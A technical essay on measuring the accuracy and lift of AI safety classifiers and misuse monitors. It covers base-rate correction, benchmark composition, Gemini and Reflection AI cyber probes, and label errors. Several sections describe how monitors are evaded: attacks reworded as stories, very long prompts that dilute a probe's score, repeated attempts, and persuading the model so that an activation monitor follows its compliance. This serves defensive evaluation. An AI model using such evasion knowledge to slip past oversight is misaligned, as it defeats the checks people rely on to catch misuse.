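Elkan's rule needs the actual probability that a request is harmful. A score from a classifier trained on a balanced set can be badly wrong as a probability in deployment, even if it was accurate on that set. Under a pure prevalence shift, the correction is to add a constant to the score's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)):

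new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π_new/(1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old/(1 − π_old))

If the base rate drops from 50% to 0.01%, the constant is −9.21, which divides the odds by 9,999.

| Score on a balanced set | Corrected probability at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 0.98% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

If a catch is worth 1,000 false alarms, the service should act when the corrected probability is above about 0.1%, which corresponds to an original score of 90.9%. If the developer forgot the correction and applied the 0.1% threshold to the original score, the service would flag requests whose chance of being harmful was as low as one in ten million.

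The correction changes the right threshold but not the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every request's log-odds. It therefore doesn't change the ROC curve or the lift curve on any given set of traffic. A team that reads the highest-scoring 1% of requests would read the same ones with or without the correction.

Williams points out that changing the proportion of positives in the training data should likewise shift a probabilistic classifier's threshold without changing the results it can achieve. Real training methods don't always work this way. Elkan notes that C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, often prunes a tree down to a single answer when one class is rare. That tree can't rank cases, and adjusting the threshold doesn't fix this.

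*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be and how well the correction can work. The study tested a public model that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate the probability of each of 11 heart conditions, and of having any of them. Among 45,878 hospital patients, 0.6% had a significant build-up of fluid around the heart, but the model's average probability for this condition was 38.8%.

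Otabor and colleagues shifted the log-odds of the model's predictions using only the frequency of each condition in its training data. On the benchmark released with the model, the average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 25.1 percentage points to 1.4. Among the hospital patients, the corrected probability of fluid around the heart still averaged about 2.2%, more than three times the true rate, partly because the condition was rarer there than in the training data. When a condition is rare, an error of a few percentage points or less can be large relative to the true rate.

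The uncorrected scores were still useful for ranking. If doctors could scan only 10% of the patients and chose the ones with the highest overall scores, they would find 19.1% of those with heart disease, a lift of 1.91. The highest possible lift was 2.12, because 47.2% of these patients had heart disease.

### What happens without the correction?

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues trained neural networks on 30 medical tasks, using X-rays, microscope images and other scans. They tested each network on a balanced set and then on sets with increasingly unequal classes, up to a ratio of ten to one. The networks' probabilities generally became less accurate as the imbalance grew.

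Temperature scaling, a popular remedy, did not solve the problem. It divides all of a network's raw outputs by the same number, so it can make the network more or less confident but can't add the constant that a new base rate requires. When Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class and weighted the calibration data to match the new frequencies, the error stayed close to zero throughout the range.

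The better probabilities also led to better decisions. On the 24 tasks with two classes, recalibration reduced errors by 25% on average compared with the original scores. Godau and colleagues weighted every error equally. Thresholds tuned on the balanced set did not carry over to sets with unequal classes.

Some published scores remained unreliable after recalibration. F1 changed by as much as 0.46 between the balanced set and the most unequal one without recalibration, and by as much as 0.35 with it, because F1 itself depends on the base rate. Godau and colleagues also looked at 53 papers that had used the same data and found that only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

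The results probably understate the danger for AI screening. Going from a balanced set to a ratio of ten to one shifts the log-odds by only 2.3, while going to a base rate of one in 10,000 shifts them by 9.21. Weighting misses and false alarms equally is also unrealistic for a safeguard, where a miss may be thousands of times worse than a false alarm.

The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate. Godau and colleagues found that slightly wrong estimates still worked well, and a follow-up, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that software can estimate the rates accurately from unlabelled data. Estimating the rate would be much harder when one request in 10,000 is harmful. If a classifier's false positive rate is about 0.1% and the developer knows it only to within a tenth of its value, the uncertainty in the number of false alarms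 is as large as the number of harmful requests.

Flores and colleagues suggest averaging a classifier's cost-weighted performance over a range of plausible base rates. A rough range can be enough to choose a classifier. If catching one harmful request is worth 1,000 false alarms, B is better than A at every base rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so a developer who is confident of that range can choose B and adjust the threshold later.

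## What if the requests change, and not only their proportions?

If the requests themselves change, a classifier's lift can rise or fall even at the same base rate, and a different classifier can become the best. The formulas so far can predict performance in deployment from a test result only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Both rates are averages over many kinds of request, so a change in the mix of kinds usually changes them.

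Here is an invented classifier that flags four kinds of request at four fixed rates.

| Kind of request | Chance of a flag | Share of its group in the test | Share of its group in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | 0.1% | 50% of benign | 99% of benign |
| Hard negative | 10% | 50% of benign | 1% of benign |
| Subtly harmful | 60% | 10% of harmful | 70% of harmful |
| Blatantly harmful | 99% | 90% of harmful | 30% of harmful |

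Recall falls from 95.1% in the test to 71.7% in deployment, because blatant requests are easier to catch. The false positive rate falls by a much larger proportion, from 5.05% to 0.2%, so the likelihood ratio rises from 18.8 to 360. A developer who relied on the test would expect a lift of about 19 when one request in 10,000 is harmful, but the actual lift would be 348.

Testing can also overestimate lift. The jailbreak detector of Tehabsim and colleagues raised false alarms nearly five times as often among real users as on curated prompts, so an estimate based on the curated prompts would have been too high.

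### Medical tests have the same problem

Doctors traditionally treat sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) as fixed properties of a test. In the largest check of this assumption, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (2023), Murad, Lin and colleagues analysed 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses, each pooling studies of similar tests. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the studies where the disease was rarest with those where it was more common.

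In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test would detect a sick person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter. The odds that it would clear a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% where the disease is rare. With these odds ratios, its sensitivity would be 85.5% and its specificity 80.9% where the disease is common, so its likelihood ratio would drop from 8 to 4.5.

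Prevalence probably doesn't cause most of this directly. Murad and colleagues think the "spectrum effect" explains part of it. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and tests make most of their mistakes on people near the dividing line. A specialist clinic sees more patients with the disease than a family doctor does, and its patients also tend to be sicker, which makes the disease easier to detect.

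The likelihood ratio of a single test can differ greatly between groups of people. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people whose systolic blood pressure was 100–140 mm Hg, but only 3.8 in people with higher pressure.

If AI screening followed the medical pattern, classifiers would have lower recall, fewer false alarms and higher likelihood ratios in deployment than on test sets with many harmful requests. I don't think developers should count on this, because the medical figures are averages over very different tests and may partly reflect differences in the thresholds the studies used. The jailbreak detector is also a counterexample. The medical evidence is more useful as a reason to doubt that test-set error rates will hold in deployment than as a guide to how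 they will change.

### What do guardrail benchmarks contain?

Public benchmarks contain mixtures of prompts that no service is likely to receive. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares safety classifiers on three datasets. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the classifiers.

One of the datasets, ToxicChat, has 5,083 prompts from users of a public chatbot demo, and roughly 7% of them are toxic. Another, XSTest, supplied the hard negatives for the test of the Jev guardrail. The third, WildGuardTest, has 1,699 prompts, some written by people and some synthetic. Lift can be at most about 14 on ToxicChat and 2.25 on XSTest.

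The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. This stops ToxicChat from dominating, but XSTest's 450 handwritten prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083 real ones. A classifier that wrongly flags XSTest's hard negatives can therefore rank below one that raises more false alarms on ordinary chat.

BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful. It also has more than 5,000 adversarial variants, such as prompts in code or placed inside a story. Half of a classifier's score depends on its false positive rate on benign direct prompts, a quarter on its recall on harmful direct prompts, and a quarter on its recall on harmful adversarial prompts.

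The score leaves out borderline prompts and benign prompts in jailbreak form because their labels are more debatable. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which presents the results, reports that some commercial products flag anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but the score doesn't penalise them for this. That matters little to a service whose users never write such prompts, but could matter a lot to one whose users enjoy elaborate role-play.

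### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026 Google DeepMind published unusually detailed results for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that read the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++ reads Claude's. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

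Cyberattacks are a hard case because harmful requests resemble the everyday work of security staff. Some benign prompts are hard negatives, such as questions about how a past breach happened and requests to check code for vulnerabilities, while others come from ordinary traffic. The attacks range from short direct requests, which security experts collected and labelled, to conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns.

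The next table shows four of the 16 classifiers they tested. The "selected" probe, which they used for further experiments, scores short stretches of text and takes the highest score. The AlphaEvolve probe comes from a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the most successful ones. The other two classifiers are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each prompted to look for misuse.

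| Test set | AlphaEvolve probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short, hard negatives | 5.37% | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn, hard negatives | 6.56% | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Very long, ordinary | 1.72% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
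| Short, direct | 9.74% | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Multi-turn | 32.05% | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Very long | 4.76% | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
| Known jailbreaks | 11.28% | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 27.61% | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |

No classifier is best on every row. To combine the rows into one score, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts by 50, the rate of missed attacks by 5 and the false positive rate on hard negatives by 2. They wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts but would accept some on security questions.

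Weighting missed attacks a tenth as heavily as false alarms on ordinary prompts is equivalent to setting π·V/((1 − π)·C) to 0.1. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, these weights imply that a catch is worth about 1,000 false alarms (V/C ≈ 1,000), as in the earlier examples. If only one in a million is harmful, they imply that a catch is worth about 100,000 false alarms.

If all false alarms are equally bad, the weights of 50 and 2 also imply that hard negatives make up 2/52, or 3.8%, of benign requests. A service for security professionals would presumably receive a much higher share. The hard negatives also did not affect the probes' thresholds, because the validation data used to set those thresholds contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks.

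### When hard negatives reverse the order

Each type of benign prompt gives a different likelihood ratio. The first two columns below use short direct attacks, and the last two use attacks of the same type as the benign prompts.

| Classifier | Short, ordinary | Short, hard negatives | Multi-turn, hard negatives | Very long, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve probe | 903 | 16.8 | 10.4 | 55 |
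| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 420 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 433 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 305 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 134 |
| Selected probe | 131 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 79 |

On short prompts, the AlphaEvolve probe's likelihood ratio is 54 times as high against ordinary traffic as against hard negatives. Flash's likelihood ratio is more than twice the selected probe's against ordinary traffic, but less than half the selected probe's against hard negatives.

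Real traffic contains both types of benign prompt. If a fraction h of benign requests are hard negatives, the overall false positive rate is

FPR = (1 − h)·FPR_ordinary + h·FPR_hard

Flash and the selected probe both catch 91.42% of short attacks, so whichever has the lower false positive rate has the higher lift. Flash's false positive rate is 0.3% + 13.79%·h, and the selected probe's is 0.7% + 6.01%·h. The rates are equal when 7.78·h = 0.4, or h = 5.1%, so Flash has the higher lift when hard negatives are rarer than 5.1%, and the selected probe does when they are more common.

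At fixed thresholds, the order changes when hard negatives reach 5.1% of benign traffic, whether one request in 100 is harmful or one in a million, because this calculation doesn't use the base rate. The table shows how the likelihood ratios change with the mix of benign traffic.

| Hard negatives among benign requests | AlphaEvolve probe | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
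| 0% | 903 | 420 | 305 | 131 |
| 1% | 591 | 317 | 209 | 120 |
| 5% | 248 | 160 | 92.4 | 91.4 |
| 10% | 144 | 98.7 | 54.4 | 70.3 |
| 50% | 33.0 | 24.3 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| 100% | 16.8 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 13.6 |

Even a few hard negatives can cause a large share of a classifier's false alarms if it rarely flags other benign requests. When hard negatives are 1% of benign requests, they cause about a third of the AlphaEvolve probe's false alarms.

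When two classifiers have different recall, the same method works with the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio (LR), because 1/LR for the whole mix is the weighted average of 1/LR for its parts. The selected probe has a higher LR than Pro only when hard negatives exceed about 45% of benign requests. The AlphaEvolve probe has the highest LR against both types of short benign prompt, so it also has the highest LR in every mix of the two.

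A company could therefore need different classifiers for different products. Security questions are probably well under 5% of requests to a general chatbot, which would favour Flash over the selected probe if only lift mattered. A tool for finding software vulnerabilities might receive almost nothing but security questions. Cost also matters, and the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. Kramár and colleagues tried sending Flash only the prompts that the probe was unsure about, which were less than 10% of the total. This combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

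### How firm is this order?

The paper's appendix lists 33,132 ordinary short prompts in the test set but doesn't give the number of hard negatives. All but one of the 16 published rates for short hard negatives are whole multiples of 1/149, so the test set almost certainly had 149 short hard negatives. Flash flagged 21 of them, the selected probe and Pro flagged 10 each, and the AlphaEvolve probe flagged 8. The recall figures also fit a total of 431 short attacks, although the appendix lists 918.

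Flash therefore flagged only 11 more hard negatives than the selected probe. The two would tie at 9.0% instead of 5.1% if Flash had flagged five fewer, and at 3.6% if it had flagged five more. It is reasonable to believe that the order reverses, but not that it does so at exactly 5%. The AlphaEvolve probe's lead on hard negatives is much less certain, since it flagged only two fewer than Pro or the selected probe.

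Flash's advantage over the selected probe is much better supported on ordinary prompts. If the appendix gives the right number of prompts, Flash flagged about 100 of them and the selected probe about 230. But the paper rounds rates below 1% to one decimal place, so the AlphaEvolve probe's 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and its likelihood ratio could be anything from about 600 to 1,800.

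Randomness in training adds more uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. When they simulated repeating this process, the selected type had a lower weighted error than the AlphaEvolve type 51% of the time. The large gap between the two on ordinary prompts might disappear if the probes were trained again.

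### Longer prompts

The classifiers' ranking also changes with prompt length. The AlphaEvolve probe ranks first of the four on short ordinary traffic but last on very long prompts, which average more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Pro ranks first on the long prompts, although its likelihood ratio of 433 is based on only about two false alarms among 812 prompts.

Two of the other probes did far worse. One averages its score over every token. The other takes the highest score that each of its components gives to any token and adds these up. On short prompts, their likelihood ratios were 82 and 81. On very long prompts, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks, because harmless code diluted the harmful passage. The summing probe caught every attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary prompts, presumably because a longer prompt has more tokens that might score high. Their likelihood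 ratios fell to 1.7 and 1.2, hardly better than flagging at random.

No number of short test prompts could have revealed this. Training on long prompts fixed the problem for a similar probe but made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts alone.

### Reflection AI's cyber probe

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Reflection AI's model Beam as it works. The paper reports that the probe catches 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of benign traces. A reader could easily calculate the wrong likelihood ratio from these figures, because the first is a percentage of chunks and the second is a percentage of traces.

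The 93.1% and 5% rates have different units, so dividing one by the other, which gives 18.6, doesn't produce a likelihood ratio. A trace is the full record of a session, including the model's reasoning and tool use. A chunk is a part of a trace that contains one request, action or explanation. The paper also gives rates in matching units, all at the same setting.

| Harmful items caught | Benign items flagged | LR |
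|---|---|---|
| 93.1% of chunks | 10.83% of all benign chunks | 8.6 |
| 93.1% of chunks | 0.80% of chunks in wholly benign traces | 116 |
| 94.1% of traces | 5.44% of benign traces | 17.3 |
| 94.1% of traces | 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions | 168 |

The first two rows differ because the probe flags 21.0% of the benign chunks in harmful traces. The three false positive rates imply that about half of the benign chunks in the test came from harmful traces. If only one trace in 10,000 were harmful, almost none would, and the false positive rate for chunks would be close to 0.80%, the rate in benign traces. A pure prevalence shift among traces therefore also changes the mix of benign chunks, even if each type of trace stays the same.

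Some of those false alarms may be correct. Alfano and colleagues looked at chunks of harmful traces that were flagged even though a language model had labelled the chunks benign, and many of them appeared to be harmful.

The last two rows of the table differ because the benign test traces are unusually hard. They include material from attack campaigns and from companies that supply cybersecurity data. About 45% of the traces in the part labelled "deployment data" contain harm, so even that part is not a random sample of traffic. The probe flagged 2.48% of benign traces from Reflection AI's synthetic campaign, 6.93% of those from deployment and 19.3% of those from the security company Gray Swan.

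The ordinary coding sessions come from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' conversations with coding agents. The likelihood ratio of 168 is a rough guess at best, because it combines the false-alarm rate on SWE-chat with recall from the main test. Real misuse among ordinary coders might be harder or easier to spot than the harmful traces in that test.

The comparison with other classifiers also depends on the benign items. Alfano and colleagues tested three language models as monitors, with thresholds set to the same 5% target. The middle column below uses CyberSecEval, with 1,000 harmful requests and 750 benign cybersecurity requests.

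| Monitor | LR on test traces | LR on CyberSecEval | Ordinary coding sessions flagged, of 3,217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 17.3 | 13.7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.8 | 25.8 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 17.2 | 23.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.1 | 33.0 | 3 |

The four are close together on the test traces, but the probe raised many more false alarms than the others on ordinary coding. The comparison is not quite fair, because the language models judged whole sessions using separate thresholds, while the probe checked every token as it arrived. The probe also caught far more harmful chunks than any of the three language models (93.1%, compared with 72.7% for the best of them) and needs much less computation. Still, a developer who saw only the first column could not tell that the false alarms could differ so much.

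### Attackers adapt

Unlike the diseases that medical tests screen for, attackers can study a safeguard and change their requests until some get through. This lowers recall, and if the false positive rate stays the same, the likelihood ratio falls in the same proportion.

Changing the form of an attack affects some classifiers more than others. The selected Gemini probe caught 97.6% of known jailbreaks and 91.4% of direct attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the same kind of attacks as stories, the probe's recall fell to 57.5%, while Flash's fell only to 79.4%. If all attacks took this form, the selected probe would have higher lift than Flash only if hard negatives made up more than about 12% of benign traffic, instead of 5%.

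An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of escaping the classifier, then after five attempts there is a 92% chance that at least one has escaped, but a 99% chance that at least one has been flagged. A service that only blocks individual requests would probably fail to stop this attacker, but it would probably find them if it reviewed the accounts behind flagged requests.

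Tests on recorded attacks don't measure how attackers would adapt to a detector. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 15,507 attempts to misuse Beam, and 8.27% succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks and found that the Iris probe missed 87 of the 1,282. But Shade received no feedback from the probe. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours Shade tried to elicit, the probe missed at least one successful attack, and an attacker who learned which attacks it missed could reuse them.

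Monitors that read a model's activations may also share the model's weaknesses. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested such monitors on 15 models, using harmful and benign prompts that they reworded, made more persuasive or wrapped in jailbreaks. On every model, a published monitor called Latent Guard ranked the prompts less accurately than a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

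Monitors that read the activations just before the model's reply did better, catching 44% of harmful prompts, compared with the 32% that the models refused at the same false positive rate. But their scores largely followed each model's decision about whether to refuse, so an attacker who persuades the model to comply could also lower the monitor's score. Mishra and colleagues also found that part of the monitors' advantage came from refusals that their automatic labelling had missed.

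Attackers' adaptation can bias a comparison between an existing classifier and a possible replacement. If attackers have spent months learning to evade the existing one, recent traffic will contain many attacks it misses, and the replacement will look better partly because nobody has yet tried to evade it. Its advantage may shrink once it is in use. A fairer test would give attackers the same time and feedback against both classifiers, and measure false alarms on the benign requests the product receives.

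## How accurately can lift be measured when harmful examples are scarce?

At a fixed threshold, the accuracy of a lift estimate usually depends more on the number of false alarms in the test than on the number of harmful examples. A strict classifier raises few false alarms even in a large test, so developers can often measure its lift only to within a factor of two or worse. If the service flags a fixed share of its traffic instead, the number of harmful examples matters more.

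### Ten false alarms in 100,000 benign requests

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.01% of benign ones, for a likelihood ratio (LR) of 9,000. In a test on 100,000 benign requests, it would raise about 10 false alarms. A developer who sees exactly 10 can't conclude that the false positive rate is 0.01%, because a classifier that averages 5 or 18 false alarms per test could also produce 10 by chance. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the LR at different test sizes, assuming recall is exactly 90%.

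| False alarms | Benign requests tested | Interval for the false positive rate | Interval for LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0003%–0.056% | 1,600–360,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.0048%–0.018% | 4,900–18,800 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0081%–0.012% | 7,400–11,100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.0094%–0.0106% | 8,500–9,600 |

The uncertainty in lift also depends on the base rate. With 10 false alarms, lift is between about 3,290 and 6,520 if one request in 10,000 is harmful, but between 4,870 and 18,400 if one in a million is. When harm is more common, lift has a lower ceiling, so its range understates the uncertainty in LR.

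Some published rates come from small counts. The 0.38% figure in the first Constitutional Classifiers paper is about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations. If we treat that as a simple count, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23% to 0.59%. A sample of that size would be too small to measure the 0.05% flag rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, since it would contain only two or three flags.

### What if there are no false alarms?

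If a test on n benign items produces no false alarms, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3/n. At that rate, a test of the same size would produce no false alarms 5% of the time.

A developer who claims an LR of at least 10,000 at 90% recall has to show that the false positive rate is at most 0.009%. That takes about 33,000 benign items with no false alarms, about 53,000 with one, or about 70,000 with two.

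A classifier that barely meets the claim will almost always fail the test on 33,000 items. Even a classifier with an LR of 30,000 would raise one false alarm on average and pass only 37% of the time, so developers should plan for a test much larger than the minimum.

In Reflection AI's comparison of monitors, GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged three. GLM's true flag rate could be as high as 0.093%, the rate measured for DeepSeek, so these results are weak evidence that GLM is better.

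### The standard error of the likelihood ratio

As *Compbdt* (2020) points out, a likelihood ratio is the ratio of two independent proportions, so the usual standard error for such a ratio applies. If a classifier flags TP of P harmful items and FP of N benign ones, then approximately

SE(ln LR) = √(1/TP − 1/P + 1/FP − 1/N)

The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio (LR) runs from LR / e^(1.96·SE) to LR × e^(1.96·SE), where SE is the standard error of ln(LR). If the classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful items and 10 of 100,000 benign ones, the LR is 9,000, the SE is 0.316, and the interval is 4,840 to 16,700.

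With only 100 harmful items, 90 of them flagged, the interval hardly changes (4,830 to 16,800). The ten false alarms contribute 0.1 to the sum under the square root, and the harmful items only about 0.001. A budget for more data is better spent on benign items, because a million of them would narrow the interval to about 7,300 to 11,100.

This depends on high recall. If a classifier catches five of 100 harmful items, those items contribute 0.19, nearly twice as much as ten false alarms do. A small set of harmful items may also be unrepresentative, and the formula does not account for this.

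The approximation is poor when there are very few false alarms. For example, the stricter Jev guardrail blocked one of 250 benign prompts, and the approximate interval for its LR is 32 to 1,620. Using an exact interval for the false positive rate gives an LR of about 42 to 9,100, even if we ignore the uncertainty in recall.

Several programs calculate intervals that are better suited to small counts. *EvalTest* (Ayad, 2026) describes a free program that uses the Wilson interval for recall and the false positive rate, because the usual textbook interval works badly for proportions near 0 or 1. The program also calculates precision at any base rate the user enters. To find the limits on precision, it calculates precision for every combination of the limits on recall and the false positive rate, then keeps the lowest and highest values, a method Ayad calls conservative. Dividing the precision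 limits by the base rate gives limits on lift.

### When the service flags a fixed share

A developer can also estimate lift by dividing the share of known harmful prompts a classifier catches by the share of real traffic it flags. If the classifier flags 0.05% of 10 million exchanges, the 5,000 flags are enough to measure that share to within about 3%. If it also catches 90 of 100 known harmful prompts, recall is between 83% and 94%, and lift is between about 1,650 and 1,890. This is far more accurate than an estimate from ten false alarms, if the known prompts are representative.

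The number of harmful examples limits how precisely a test can compare two classifiers. When a service flags 1% of traffic and harm is rare, classifier A's recall is about 65% and B's is about 85%. In a test with 100 harmful prompts for each classifier, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points, so the test would probably identify the better one. But if the recalls were 85% and 90%, the margin would be 9 points, larger than the 5-point difference, and the worse classifier could easily score higher.

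### Reweight the data instead of thinning it

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* gives a bound on the error in precision that holds at any base rate. If the margins of error on recall and the false positive rate are each expressed as a percentage of the measured value, the gap between the highest and lowest precision consistent with those margins is at most the larger of the two percentages.

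In the paper's example, recall is 60%, give or take 6 percentage points, and the false positive rate is 0.1%, give or take 0.01 points. Both margins are 10% of the measured value, so the highest and lowest precision they allow differ by at most 10 points. If the margin on the false positive rate grows to just 0.05 points, this bound rises to 50 points, and the actual gap can reach 31 points. If each margin holds with 95% confidence, both hold with only about 90% confidence.

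The bound is less reassuring for lift than for precision. With the original 10% margins and a base rate of one in 10,000, precision is between 4.7% and 6.8%, a range of about two percentage points. But lift is between 468 and 683, because dividing by a small base rate magnifies the absolute error.

The same paper tests two ways of estimating precision at a new base rate: discarding benign examples until the test set matches that rate, or keeping every example and adjusting the precision formula. The test used an image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in photographs. One in 1,000 photographs showed an agama, and the target base rate was one in 100.

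To reach that rate by thinning, the researchers had to discard about nine-tenths of the other photographs, which left 5,000 in total. They did this 30 times with different random selections, and the resulting precision-recall curves varied considerably. Reweighting the full set instead gives a single curve that uses all the data.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the full set would contain about 50 false alarms and each thinned set about five, so the standard error would rise from 14% of the rate to 45%. The full set also has sampling error, especially in recall, because it contains only about 50 agamas. The experiment therefore shows how much noise thinning adds, but not how close the reweighted curve is to the truth.

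Shmueli's resampling adds the same kind of noise, although averaging over 50 samples removes most of it.

### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the labels are right. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of benign requests as harmful, harmful requests appear about eleven times as common as they are. In the worked case with 10 million requests, the labeller marks 10,999 as harmful, but only 1,000 of them are harmful.

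The effect on lift depends on which benign requests the labeller gets wrong. The next table uses the classifier from the worked case, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and assumes that the labeller recognises every harmful request.

| | Correct labels | Labeller's errors unrelated to the classifier's | Labeller and classifier make the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured prevalence | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
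| Measured recall | 90% | 8.3% | 99.1% |
| Measured precision | 8.3% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Measured lift | 826 | 76 | 909 |

Measured precision hardly changes when the classifier's errors are unrelated to the labeller's, but measured lift falls by more than nine-tenths because the measured base rate is too high. If the classifier makes the same errors as the labeller, measured lift looks plausible even though nearly all the other measurements are wrong. If two equally good classifiers differed only in whether they shared the labeller's errors, the one that did would appear to have twelve times the lift of the other.

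A labeling model and a safety classifier could realistically make the same mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing company Pinterest uses a language model to label content every day. When experts check the model's false positives, they typically find material close to the policy line, which a safety classifier is also likely to flag.

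Dobi and colleagues use a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to recover the true prevalence from the measured one. If the labeller recognises a fraction r of harmful items and wrongly marks a fraction f of benign ones, then

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With a measured prevalence of 0.11%, an f of 0.1% and an r of 1, this gives the correct prevalence, 0.01%. But if the developer thinks f is 0.09%, the answer doubles to 0.02%, and if they think it is 0.11%, the answer is zero. Estimating the prevalence to within half its true value requires knowing f to within 5%. That would take about 1,500 observed mistakes, and so about 1.5 million benign items with trustworthy labels.

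Missed harmful items are much less of a problem than false positives. A labeller that misses 10% of harmful items lowers the measured prevalence by only 10%. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their labelling prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. They also check the labeller on items drawn in the same way as the main sample, because its error rates may differ on a convenient test set.

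When harm is rare, having experts recheck every request marked harmful seems better than using the correction. In a test with 100,000 benign requests, a labeller with an f of 0.1% would wrongly mark only about 100 as harmful, few enough for a small team to read.

### Comparing classifiers without knowing the base rate

When two classifiers flag the same share of the same traffic, the ratio of their lifts equals the ratio of their true positives. If the shares differ, a developer can multiply the ratio of true positives by the inverse ratio of the flagged shares, which can be measured without labels.

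Reviewers can find out which classifier is better without reading every request. Suppose classifiers A and B each flag 100,000 of 10 million requests, including 60,000 that both flag. A catches 650 harmful requests and B catches 847, including 600 that both catch.

| | Requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 60,000 | 600 |
| Flagged only by A | 40,000 | 50 |
| Flagged only by B | 40,000 | 247 |

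B catches 197 more harmful requests than A, and this difference comes entirely from the requests that only one classifier flagged. The developer needs to label the 60,000 shared requests only to find the ratio of the lifts (1.30) as well as the difference in catches. A sample is enough to show which classifier has the higher lift. If reviewers read 4,000 of the 40,000 requests that only A flagged and 4,000 of the 40,000 that only B flagged, they find about five harmful requests in A's sample and 25 in B's, a gap too large to put down to chance.

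Some label errors also cancel when one count is subtracted from the other. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of benign requests as harmful, they add about four to each count, so five and 25 become nine and 29, and the difference is still 20. The errors don't cancel if the reviewers make the same mistakes as one classifier but not the other.

Medical researchers have long used this approach because they can't justify an invasive follow-up test for everyone who screens negative. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021) explain in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* that trials of this kind can't measure either test's recall, but can estimate the ratio of the two recalls and the ratio of the two false positive rates. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the ratio of the tests' likelihood ratios.

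The comparison can go wrong if the tests screen different people. In a Dutch trial of cervical cancer screening, some women took their own samples and others had a health worker take them. More women withdrew from the second group, and those who withdrew may have been at higher risk. Prevalence among the remaining women could then have differed between the groups, which would bias the usual estimate.

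A developer that sent half of its users through each classifier could have a similar problem, because attackers who faced the stricter one might leave or open new accounts. The developer can avoid this by running both classifiers on the same traffic without acting on the results.

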